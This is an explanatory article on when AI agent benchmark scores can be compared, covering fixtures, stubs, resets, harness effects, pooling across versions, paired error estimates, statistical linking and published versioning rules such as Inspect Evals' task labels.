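# When AI agent benchmark results can be compared: scenario versions, fixtures, stubs and resets

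## What is compared and what is held constant in an agent benchmark

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well AI agents carry out work on a computer, such as repairing a program or changing a flight booking. An agent is a language model together with the software that runs it. It acts over many steps in a prepared environment, such as a copy of a website or a folder of source code. A program or another model then scores the result. Companies use these scores to choose between products, and researchers use them to test whether a change improved an agent.

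Both uses depend on comparing scores, and the comparison is sound only if both sides faced the same test. This is fairly easy to ensure with an ordinary question-and-answer test, where the tester checks the model's answer against a key. The question's wording and the marking rule matter, but the computer's speed doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) contrasts this with programming benchmarks for agents, where the model installs packages and runs its own tests as it goes, so the computing environment affects the work itself. On this view, two agents with different computing resources or time limits have taken different tests.

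Each action also changes what the agent sees next, unlike in a quiz, where a wrong answer doesn't change the next question. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a small divergence at one step can alter the next action and affect the rest of the attempt.

### One run of an airline refund task

In an invented example, a customer bought a $320 airline ticket twenty hours ago and now wants to cancel it for a refund. The airline gives a full refund to the original card to anyone who cancels within 24 hours of booking. The agent staffs the service desk and can look up bookings, cancel them, send refund requests and write to the customer. This task is a *scenario*, which consists of the instructions, environment, data, limits and grader needed to run and score it.

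A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one scenario. It begins when a script loads the *fixture*, the prepared data and files the scenario starts with. Here it is a customer database that contains the $320 booking, plus a clock that always starts at the same date and time. The payment service is a *stub*, a stand-in for a real service that returns prepared or computed replies. This one records each refund request and returns a confirmation number. The customer is a *simulated user*, a second model with private instructions to ask for the refund and to give the booking number when the agent asks for it.

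Then the *harness* takes over. This software prompts the model, offers it tools, manages its context (the text the model sees at each step) and ends the run. Many papers call it a scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as three procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*). *C* builds the context from the current state, *U* executes the action the model chose and updates the state, and *T* determines whether to stop. The three repeat until *T* ends the run. The agent is the pair (*m*, *h*) of model and harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same division into model and harness, but calls the infrastructure that launches runs and collects grades the "evaluation harness". Here "harness" on its own always means the software around the model.

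A good run of the refund scenario might take a dozen steps. The agent asks for the booking number, looks up the booking, compares its time with the clock, asks the customer to confirm, cancels, sends the refund request and reports the confirmation number. The run stops when the customer ends the conversation or at 30 steps, whichever comes first. The *grader* (also called a verifier or evaluator), which is the code or model that scores the run, then examines the database. The run passes if the booking has the status "cancelled", there is exactly one refund of $320 to the right card, and nothing else has changed. If any of these conditions is not met, the run fails even if the agent's closing message reports success.

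The *reset* comes last and returns the environment to its declared starting state before the next run. A script restores the database from a *snapshot* and empties the payment service's log. A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment, or of outside content such as a web page, that is used in place of the live original. Evaluators usually run each scenario several times because a model's output varies between attempts.

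Real benchmarks are close to this example. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, uses a language model to play the customer, and stops the agent after 30 actions. Its grader compares the final database with the single outcome that the airline's policy allows, and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The policy fixes the current time at 3 p.m. on May 15, 2024, and a 24-hour cancellation rule depends on it. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) packages whole websites with their data in containers. To reset a website, the evaluator deletes the used container and starts a fresh one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Newer benchmarks have more parts to keep track of. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 31 self-hosted websites that stand in for services such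 as email, banking and team chat, and in some tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working.

### Small changes that move the score

Each part of the refund scenario offers a way to change the result without touching the model or its harness.

| Part | A small change | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixture (customer database) | The booking time moves from 20 to 26 hours before the scenario's clock | The policy now rules out a refund. An agent that rightly refuses fails a check that still requires one |
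| Stub (payment service) | The reply changes from "refund accepted" to "request received" | Some agents treat the refund as unconfirmed and send it again, and the check finds two refunds |
| Simulated user | A different model plays the customer and gives the booking number in its first message | The agent needs fewer steps, and a few more runs finish in time |
| Step limit | 30 steps become 20 | Every run that needed 24 steps now fails |
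| Grader (database check) | The check starts to compare the free-text field "reason for cancellation" | Correct refunds fail because of their wording |
| Reset (restore step) | The script restores the database but not the payment log | From the second run on, the payment service rejects the refund as a duplicate |

Some of these would show up quickly. If the reset fails, nearly every run after the first fails too, and somebody looks into it. The new payment reply is more troublesome because it hurts only agents that tend to retry. It can therefore reverse the ranking of two agents while barely changing the average over all agents.

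The model that plays the customer can also affect an agent's score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept one agent fixed on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate ranged from 64% to 92%, a difference of 14 tasks. Each task was run only once per customer model, so some of that difference is chance, but probably not all of it.

### Three comparisons and what each must hold constant

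Suppose the airline wants to know which of two models to build its service agent on. It runs both under one harness and changes only the model. The system prompt, the tool descriptions, the way the harness shortens a long conversation, the rule for retrying a malformed tool call, and the whole scenario must stay the same. The harness is a condition of this test, like the fixture or the step limit. Zhu and colleagues hold that the result then supports only the claim that one model did better than the other under the declared set-up.

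Changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax on SWE-bench-45, a set of software-repair tasks, when both ran under the Codex CLI harness, but MiniMax was ahead under OpenCode. Both results are valid, but each describes the models as run under a particular harness. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared four models under two harnesses on scientific work and found that neither harness consistently helped or hurt. It concludes that a model's score is meaningless unless the harness is known.

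*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts two designs for comparing models. Evaluators can lock a single harness for all models, or they can run each model under each harness and report how much of the variation comes from each. Locking the harness requires far fewer runs, but no harness is neutral. Zhu and colleagues warn that putting a new model into a harness designed around another model may mostly measure whether the new model and the harness fit together.

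A company that wants to buy a finished service agent, by contrast, has no reason to care whether a good result comes from the model or the harness. The harness is therefore tested as part of the agent instead of being held constant, along with its prompts, memory and retry rules, and vendors may tune all of these. *MedicalHarness* compares harnesses in this way, running each one as released and counting its prompts, tool formats and stopping rules as part of it. Everything outside the agent has to stay constant, which in the refund scenario means the database, the payment stub, the simulated customer, the limit and the check.

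Whether a difference between two scores is useful evidence depends on what is being compared. Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% under a standardized harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The 9.5-point gap matters to someone choosing an agent, but it is no evidence for choosing a model because both scores come from the same one.

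*ClawProBench* (2026) compared three harnesses while keeping the models, scenarios, required end states, checking code and number of runs per scenario constant. It ran four models on 68 scenarios three times under each harness, for 2,448 runs in all. Limits need particular care when harnesses differ, because a harness that sends several tool calls at once gets more done in 30 steps than one that sends them one at a time. Evaluators therefore have to define a step in a way that is fair to both, perhaps by counting tool calls.

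The remaining comparison involves a single agent, run with and without an *intervention*. An intervention is a deliberate change to the agent, such as a new system prompt or additional safety training, whose effect the evaluator wants to measure. The model, harness and scenario must otherwise stay the same, which makes this the most demanding of the three comparisons. It is also the one where people are most tempted to use last month's scores as the baseline.

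Yao and colleagues made this sort of comparison when they deleted the airline's policy from the agent's prompt. The success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8% for gpt-4o, and from 10.8% to 9.6% for gpt-3.5. They inferred that the stronger model had been following the rules at least some of the time, while the weaker one could not follow rules that complex. Both models are long obsolete, but the design is still a good one. Their main results table puts gpt-4o at 35.2% on the airline tasks with the policy in place, two points higher than the baseline in the deletion experiment. That difference is equivalent to one task out of 50. It is small compared with gpt-4o's 22-point drop, but larger than gpt-3.5's entire drop of 1.2 points.

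Even a careful evaluator can have trouble isolating the effect of an intervention, for two reasons. First, the intervention may also change the environment. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programming business software, normally gives agents the code as plain text, but in selected experiments it adds a tool that lets them compile it. The tool both equips the agent better and gives it access to a previously closed part of the environment, so the evaluator has to declare it as the thing under test. Second, the intervention may interact with a condition that was held constant. If a new prompt tells the refund agent to ask for confirmation before every action, runs get longer and some of them hit the 30-step limit. The resulting drop in score is real at that limit but might disappear if the limit were 40 steps.

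Evaluators can still vary an agent's surroundings on purpose, but undeclared differences cause problems. Zhu and colleagues treat deliberate variation as a robustness study, in which the evaluator keeps the agent fixed and changes the conditions according to a list announced beforehand.

### The rule

The *configuration* is all the conditions other than the thing being compared: scenario version, limits, hardware, software, grader and, when comparing models, the harness. A *version* is a label for one fixed state of a scenario or benchmark, and evaluators may compare results within it. The basic rule is that a changed scenario is a new version, and evaluators do not *pool* its runs with earlier ones, meaning they do not combine them into one average or ranking as if they came from the same test.

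Pooling runs from before and after a grader correction can make equally good agents look different. For example, a correction to the refund grader might raise every agent's pass rate from 50% to 70%. If agent A has 80 runs from before the correction and 20 from after it, it gets 40 + 14 = 54 passes in 100. If agent B, which is equally good, has 20 from before and 80 from after, it gets 10 + 56 = 66. B is then 12 points ahead in a pooled table, although the agents are tied when each version has its own table.

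*WingBench* (2026), which tests how agents search for better wing designs, has a policy of reporting results separately when the airflow simulation settings, the budget or the rules for judging outcomes differ. A rebuilt runtime gets its own revision and does not silently replace the original. The policy also separates corrections to the documentation from changes to the evaluator.

If every correction starts a new version, the leaderboard is empty after each one, and refilling it takes expensive runs. *BC-Bench* gives avoiding a rerun of every model after each small update as one reason for its version scheme. After a change, evaluators can *reuse* old results as they are, *regrade* the saved output, or *rerun* the agent. They can reuse results after a spelling correction in a file that no agent or grader reads. They can regrade after a correction to the refund scenario's database check,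 if they kept the final databases. They need to rerun the agent after a change to the payment stub's reply, because the agent would have read different text and might have acted differently, which saved output can't show.

Zhu and colleagues suggest avoiding some of the expense by running a few of the same agents on both versions. If the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same, maintainers may present the versions as a linked series, as long as they label them separately and include the evidence for the link. Otherwise, they should treat them as different tests.

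## Theory: when a score difference can be credited to the agent

A short algebraic argument justifies the rule against pooling. Let *S*(*a*, *c*) be the expected score of agent *a* under configuration *c*, meaning its average score if the runs could be repeated indefinitely. The configuration includes more than the scenario's own files. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs and collects benchmark tests, notes that even the programming interface through which a harness calls a model can affect the score. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

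Suppose agent A ran under configuration *c*₁ and agent B under *c*₂. The difference between their scores splits into two parts:

*S*(A, *c*₁) − *S*(B, *c*₂) = [*S*(A, *c*₁) − *S*(B, *c*₁)] + [*S*(B, *c*₁) − *S*(B, *c*₂)]

The first bracket is the agent effect, the gap between A and B under the same configuration. The second is the configuration effect, the change in B's score between configurations. Suppose A scores 40% on version 1 of a benchmark and B scores 65% on version 2, but B would have scored 35% on version 1. The difference of −25 points between the two reported scores is then the sum of an agent effect of 5 and a configuration effect of −30. A is 5 points better than B on version 1, and version 2 is 30 points easier for B.

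The two published scores can't determine this, because many different pairs add up to −25. Extra runs would estimate the 40 and the 65 more precisely, but *S*(B, *c*₁) would still be unknown. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call this an identification problem because a gap between two models may come from capability, from how well each fits the harness, from drift in the environment or from the evaluator's conventions.

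When both agents run under the same configuration, the second bracket becomes *S*(B, *c*) − *S*(B, *c*), which is zero. The evaluator doesn't need to know how hard the configuration is or which of its details matter.

### How pooling reverses a lead

Pooling across versions can do worse than separate two tied agents. It can put the weaker agent first.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
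| Agent A | 32 of 80 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| Agent B | 7 of 20 (35%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |
| A's lead | +5 points | +5 points | −13 points |

A scores 5 points higher than B on each version but 13 points lower when the runs are pooled, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because both agents score 30 points higher on version 2, which makes up 80% of B's runs but only 20% of A's. A's pooled lead is therefore 5 + 30 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −13 points.

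Overlapping conditions are not enough, since both agents faced both versions here. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) states that the average effect of a condition cancels from a comparison only when both sides share the same conditions and the same weights. Subtracting one agent's score from the other's within each version, then averaging the two results, recovers the 5-point difference.

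With so few runs, each 5-point lead has a standard error of about 12 points, so nobody could be confident of it. More data in the same proportions would make the pooled table more misleading, because the 13-point deficit would remain while its error bar shrank.

Combining different tests is sound when every agent takes all of them in equal amounts. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks rather than one raises the reliability of a ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Reliability here is the squared correlation between the observed and lasting standings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The projection assumes a balanced design, in which every model gets the same benchmarks and the same number of tasks.

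### Why subtracting an average shift fails

Subtracting the average score increase between two benchmark versions does not correct each agent's score if the change helps some agents more than others. Suppose a benchmark loosens its memory limit. Agent A, which works on one file at a time, goes from 60% to 62%. Agent B, which starts many programs at once and used to crash, goes from 50% to 70%. The average increase is 11 points, but A gained 2 and B gained 20.

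Now suppose the evaluator has only A's old score, 60, and B's new score, 70. A's true lead under the old limit is 10 points. Subtracting the agents' average shift of 11 points from B's score puts A ahead by only 1. Subtracting A's shift of 2 puts B ahead by 8. Only subtracting B's own shift of 20 gives the right answer, but the evaluator cannot know that shift without running B under the old limit, and that run already gives the score needed for the comparison.

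The general form is

*S*(*a*, *c*) = average + agent effect + configuration effect + interaction

where the interaction is whatever a particular agent gains or loses under a particular configuration beyond the two separate effects. A single correction works for every agent only if the interaction is zero, or in other words if all agents shift by the same amount. Here the shifts are 2 and 20.

Zhang and colleagues cite scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models under shared harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under a specialized harness and 34% under a general-purpose one. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. The gap was 34 points for both models, so a correction based on either would have been exactly right for the other. For o4-mini, however, the gap was nearly 48 points, so the same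 correction would miss by almost 14 points, or seven tasks. Chance could explain some of that difference.

Hardy and colleagues work out what interactions do to a ranking of models when the harness is one of the conditions. Their formula for reliability is

reliability = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*n* + *V*(model × harness)/*k* + *V*(rest)/(*nk*)]

for *n* tasks and *k* harnesses. *V*(model) is the variance of the lasting differences between models, and the two interaction terms measure how far particular tasks and particular harnesses favor particular models. The harness's own average effect doesn't appear, because it lifts every model equally and leaves the order alone. As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by *n* vanish and the harness term stays. In their data from 22 benchmarks, even unlimited further tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model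 rankings by no more than about 0.10. That reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, against 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness. So a leaderboard can be a good guide to which agent is better and a poor one to which model is better.

Some apparent interactions come from the percentage scale. An agent at 95%, for example, can't gain 20 points. Statisticians often use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes an agent from 50% to 73%, but takes one at 90% only to 96%, so unequal gains in percentage points may be equal gains in log-odds. The interaction in the memory example remains on this scale, since A gains 0.08 and B gains 0.85.

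### Paired comparison on the same tasks

Once the configuration is the same for both agents, chance remains. A pass rate on 100 tasks would come out differently on another 100 of the same kind, and somewhat differently on a second run of the same ones. The standard error gives the typical size of such deviations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out two ways to compute it for a difference between two models. If only the two averages and their separate errors are available, then

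SE(unpaired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

If both agents attempted the same *n* tasks, the evaluator can subtract task by task. Let *d*ᵢ be A's score minus B's score on task *i*, and *d̄* the average of these differences. Then

SE(paired) = √[ Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ]

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. Both pass 45, both fail 35, A alone passes 15 and B alone passes 5, so A scores 60% and B scores 50%. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 7.0 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval for A's lead of −3.7 to 23.7 points. The paired standard error is 4.4 points, which gives an interval of 1.4 to 18.6. These runs therefore support the claim that A is better only if the analysis pairs the results by task.

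Pairing scores by task makes the difference between two agents less noisy, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. This shared difficulty adds noise to each agent's average but cancels when one agent's scores are subtracted from the other's. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) likens an unpaired comparison to comparing one student's 50% on this year's exam with another's 60% on last year's, which may have been easier.

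Wang measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference in scores is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) when each model gets one attempt per question, where *p* is the accuracy of either model and *n* is the number of questions. For two agents near 50% on a 50-task benchmark, this is 7 points, so the gap must be about 14 points to be significant at the 5% level. With 500 tasks, a gap of 4.4 points is enough.

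Averaging several runs per task lowers the threshold further, by an amount that depends on how much results vary between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Five runs on each of 100 tasks are not 500 independent results, however, so Miller would average the runs within each task before computing the error.

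Tasks that share material need a similar adjustment. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Agent tasks built on the same code repository or simulated company may well be related in the same way.

A score difference on task *i* can be credited to the agent only if both agents ran the same task. Suppose the booking in the refund scenario is dated 20 hours before the scenario's clock time when agent A runs, but 26 hours before it when agent B runs later. The difference in their scores on that task then includes the effect of the fixture change. If maintainers change 12 of 100 tasks and nothing else, the two agents' results on the other 88 can still be compared.

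### What a matched comparison leaves open

Equal scores under equal conditions don't establish that two agents are equally good. Suppose A and B both pass 55 of 100 tasks, but each passes 10 that the other fails. The observed difference is zero, and its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +9 points. To claim equality, an evaluator should choose beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points and the same rate of disagreement, this takes about 310 tasks even if the scores are equal.

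The margin also depends on whether the claim is about these 100 tasks or about similar tasks in general. Wang distinguishes the noise in repeated answers to one question from the noise due to the choice of questions. The second kind matters only for the general claim, which is the one most people who read benchmarks care about.

Matching the conditions doesn't make a test fair, either. In the memory example, A wins by 10 points under the strict limit and B wins by 8 under the loose one. Both comparisons are valid, and statistics can't determine which to use. That depends on something else, perhaps how much memory the buyer's servers have. The Unified Framework paper gives another example, involving how the harness handles tool calls. Some models send tool calls through a structured interface, while others write them as text that the harness must interpret. A strict harness rejects a written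 call with one stray comma, while a lenient one repairs it. Applying the strict rule to every model matches the conditions exactly, but it still penalizes models that write their calls as text more than the others.

Zhu and colleagues accept this kind of drawback in that paper and recommend one general-purpose harness for all comparisons between models. They liken it to a wind tunnel, which doesn't reproduce real flight but lets engineers measure a wing's contribution. The analogy fits the configuration effect well. It fits interactions less well because some models are trained with a particular harness, while wings aren't designed for a particular wind tunnel.

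### Interventions and their control arms

An intervention turns agent A into a modified agent A′, and its effect under configuration *c* is *S*(A′, *c*) − *S*(A, *c*). The unmodified agent's runs are the control arm. If they are old and the benchmark has changed since, the subtraction becomes

*S*(A′, *c*₂) − *S*(A, *c*₁) = [*S*(A′, *c*₂) − *S*(A, *c*₂)] + [*S*(A, *c*₂) − *S*(A, *c*₁)]

Suppose a refund agent scores 50% on version 1 of a benchmark. The maintainers then correct the grader, and the agent scores 55% on version 2 after additional safety training. In a new control arm on version 2, the agent without that training scores 58%, so the grader correction raised the score by 8 points and the training lowered it by 3. Comparing only the 50% and 55% scores would wrongly credit the training with a 5-point gain. This error is especially likely when measuring interventions, because their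 effects are often only a few points, and a small benchmark repair can shift scores by at least as much.

Regrading saved control runs is enough if the agent could not have noticed the change. Otherwise the control arm has to run again, preferably in the same period as the treated arm and alternating with it, so that a slow server or a silent update to a hosted model affects both. An effect measured on version 1 with its own control is still valid for version 1, and evaluators can compare it with the effect on version 2 to see whether the intervention works equally well on both.

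It also helps to know how large a score difference can appear when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The earlier design it adapts also had positive controls, which are changes with a known effect. If the null test regularly produces gaps of 4 points, a 3-point gap after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention had an effect. Finding no gap is also weak evidence that it had none if the procedure fails to detect a positive control.

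The hardest interventions to test are those that alter the tools or what the tools return. For example, a filter might rewrite the payment service's reply from "request received" to "refund accepted, do not send again". If the evaluator makes this change by editing the stub, the treated and control agents no longer share a scenario. Putting the filter in the treated agent's harness instead is cleaner, because the service then gives the same raw reply to the same request in both arms, which the evaluator can confirm in the log. The grader should read the database and not the rewritten text, or the filter may change the score without changing what the agent did.

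That design measures the filter as a whole. To find out whether the warning or the new layout made the difference, the evaluator can add a third arm whose filter changes the layout but omits the warning. When an intervention combines a new tool with a new prompt, four arms (neither, each alone, and both) show what each contributes and whether the effect of one depends on the other. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a similar crossed design, varying models and harnesses independently on a fixed set of tasks. When the parts can't be separated, as with the compiler in *BC-Bench*, the evaluator can credit the gain only to the whole package.

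### Linking versions through unchanged tasks

The main alternative to keeping versions strictly apart is statistical linking. Examiners in educational testing call it equating and use it to compare students who took different tests. It requires anchors, which are elements the tests share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that these are typically common questions or common examinees. For an agent benchmark, the anchors would be tasks left unchanged between versions or agents that ran on both versions.

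An evaluator could simply compare the agents on the anchor tasks alone, as a paired comparison. Linking goes further and estimates how an agent would have done on tasks that it never attempted. The usual method is item response theory, and its simplest form, the Rasch model, is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the agent's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is 50%.

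Suppose the anchor tasks all have difficulty 0. Agent A, which ran only on version 1, passes half of them, so its ability is 0. Agent B, which ran only on version 2, passes 73% of them, so its ability is 1. B also passes half of version 2's new tasks, so their difficulty is 1. The model predicts that A would pass 27% of the new tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* as 1 / (1 + *e*^−*α*(*C* − *D*)). The slope *α* describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. Moving from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, although the two benchmarks are equally difficult. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130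 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index links versions of a benchmark as different tests, with an estimate of how they relate, instead of pooling their scores. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, enter as separate benchmarks with their own difficulties, and so do OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. If a model has scores on both versions of FrontierMath, only the score on the newer version counts. Epoch AI also rescales scores on the old version because 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers were faulty, so a raw 40% on those tiers becomes about 70%.

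There is decent evidence that it works for broad trends. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their capability estimates tracked a separate measure, the length of task a model can complete, with an *R*² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

When every agent has attempted every task, linking adds little to the ranking. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to results on 250 security tasks that each agent had attempted four times, and the fitted abilities ranked the agents in the same order as their pass rates. Linking becomes useful when some results are missing, but the ranking then depends on the assumptions used to fill the gaps.

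### Where agent benchmarks strain the link

The basic assumption is that one number describes an agent's ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that a model with higher ability must then have a higher chance of success on every question. Ho and colleagues found exceptions in their own data. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. If version 2 of an agent benchmark replaces programming tasks with visual ones, a link through the remaining programming tasks will overestimate the ability of such models.

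The anchor tasks must also stay the same, and an unchanged task file doesn't guarantee that. A new memory limit, a rebuilt runtime or a different simulated user affects every task, so there may be no anchor tasks left. Researchers who compare tests across languages face a similar problem. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses simulated data to check how many of the chosen anchors had shifted, which it calls anchor contamination. When the whole configuration has changed, choosing the most stable tasks isn't enough to link the two versions' scores, but agents that run on both versions can serve as anchors instead. Agents suit this role better than students do, because students remember the first exam.

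Fitted estimates of difficulty and ability also include the effects of anything the statistical model leaves out. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that "difficulty" may include the strictness of the grader, and "ability" the quality of the harness. The outside scores that Ho and colleagues used generally came from different harnesses for different models. Epoch AI also takes each model's best score across settings such as reasoning effort, which suits its aim of measuring the upper end of capability but not a controlled comparison of two agents.

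In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimate one ability for the model and another for the harness, then add the two, with no interaction term, to get the agent's ability. They use this to link four coding benchmarks, because leaderboards rarely share an agent but often share a model or a harness. They tested the method on combinations of model and harness that were left out of the fit, measuring how often a random success had a higher predicted chance of success than a random failure. On SWE-bench Verified this was 93.0% of the time, close to the 94.9% for a fit that had seen all the results.

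The two measures differ, so this apparent evidence against strong interactions may still be compatible with what Hardy and colleagues found. Most of a run's predictability comes from the task, and a baseline that used only each task's average pass rate already reached 85.2%. A method can therefore predict individual runs well and still put two close agents in the wrong order. Ge and colleagues caution that the simple sum may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialized harnesses.

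Sometimes the data can't separate the effects. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer models almost always run on newer harnesses, so a gain on hard tasks could come from either. The paper used LiveCodeBench, a programming test with no harness, to test whether recent models improved evenly across difficulty levels. A single rising ability explained most of the pattern seen in the agent data. But models released after September 2024 solved about 25% of the hardest problems, while their results on easy and medium problems predicted 18%. A link based on easy anchors would therefore underrate these models on new, hard tasks by about 7 percentage points. Hardy and colleagues note that when two groups of results share no models or harnesses, a statistical model can still produce an estimate, but that estimate comes from the model's prior assumptions and not from evidence.

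Anchors also become less useful as models improve rapidly. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) shows that a set of anchors gives a poor estimate of a new model's ability when that ability lies outside the range of the models used to build the set. An agent that passes every anchor task could be slightly or vastly better than the last one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that a model's index value can change when other models' results are added, because the index fits all its values jointly. This is a problem for anyone who needs a fixed baseline.

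Linking is therefore reasonable for following progress over years and across many benchmarks, where errors of a few points matter little. It is a poor way to choose between two agents with close scores or to measure an intervention. An evaluator who wants to link two versions can first run several dissimilar agents on both, fit the link to some of them, and check how well it predicts the others' scores. In the memory example, a link fitted to agent A would predict about 52% for agent B under the looser limit. B actually scores 70%, so the evaluator would need to rerun the old agents.

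## Published rules for when a change makes a new version

Maintainers usually have to decide whether a change breaks comparison with earlier scores before anyone has measured its effect, and several projects have published rules for doing so. These rules indicate which changes maintainers expect to affect scores, but not how much any particular change affects them.

The practice is older than language-model agents. OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments released in 2016 for testing programs that learn by trial and error, put a version number in each environment's name. Its developers promised to raise the number whenever an environment changed, because results from before and after the change would not be comparable. In CartPole, for example, a program earns a point for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. An attempt lasts at most 200 steps in CartPole-v0 and 500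 in CartPole-v1, so perfect balancing earns 200 points in one and 500 in the other. EleutherAI later gave a version number to each task in lm-evaluation-harness, its program for running question-and-answer tests on language models, and asked users to report the number with their scores.

RiverBench is a benchmark suite for data-processing software. Its versions have three numbers, and according to its *Versioning and releases*, results from versions that differ in more than the last number are not comparable for most purposes. The last number is for changes such as spelling fixes in the metadata.

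With a rule like this, people know not to compare two scores, but they still have to decide what to do with the old ones. Three current schemes for agent benchmarks differ in how they treat old scores.

### Inspect Evals: a number for comparability and a letter for commands

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* covers more than 200 tests that run on Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Every task has a label of the form N-X, such as 3-A. Maintainers raise N when a change could make results for the same model no longer comparable. The listed causes are changes to the data, the prompts or the scoring, bug fixes that affect results, and changes to any parameter that influences the model's behavior or its score.

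The letter in a version such as 1-C goes up when a change could break the commands people use to run the task, as when an option called "max_toks" becomes "max_tokens". The number and letter change independently and never go back, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A. If only the letter has changed, the old scores are still valid, even if a script stops working after the upgrade.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example with illustrative scores from MLE-bench, which tests agents on past machine-learning competitions and measures the share in which they submit a valid entry. Someone runs GPT-4o on version 3-A and gets 90.9%, then upgrades the software, runs GPT-5 and gets 95.5%. But the upgrade also moved MLE-bench to version 4-B, which raised the time limit per task to six minutes, so some or all of the 4.6-point gain could come from the extra time.

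There are two remedies. *Backfilling* means running the old model again on the new version, and *freezing* means installing the old version and running the new model on it. Together they fill in the missing half of this table:

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% (backfilled) |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% (frozen) | 95.5% |

GPT-5 leads by 3.5 points on version 4 and 3.1 points on version 3. The original gap of 4.6 points was the version 4 lead of 3.5 points plus the 1.1 points GPT-4o gains from the new version. The standard errors in the example are between 4 and 7 points, so none of these gaps would be convincing on its own.

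Freezing takes fewer evaluations than backfilling when there are many old models and few new ones. With ten old models and one new one, backfilling takes ten evaluations and freezing takes one. But freezing also keeps any fault that the update fixed. Backfilling is impossible if a developer has withdrawn an old model, and freezing is impossible if the old environment is no longer available. According to MLE-bench's changelog, maintainers created version 3-A because one competition, on recognizing whale calls, was no longer available, so nobody can now run the previous version in full.

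That change dates from February 19, 2026, and version 4-B followed a week later. A strict rule can therefore quickly divide a benchmark's results between versions, even when the maintainers make only routine repairs.

Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to recover an old version from the project's code history, and compares GPT-4o's scores on versions 3-A and 4-B. GPT-4o beat the median entrant in 45.5% of competitions on 3-A and 59.1% on 4-B, while its share of valid entries stayed the same. The page attributes the lower scores on 3-A to the shorter time limit. That may be right, but chance could also explain the difference, because each figure has a standard error of about 10.5 points.

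Results from two logs with the same N are not always comparable, although the same page describes them as comparable. Version 4-B also made processor and memory settings configurable, so two runs labeled 4 may have had different hardware. The label identifies only the scenario version, so evaluators have to check the rest of the configuration themselves.

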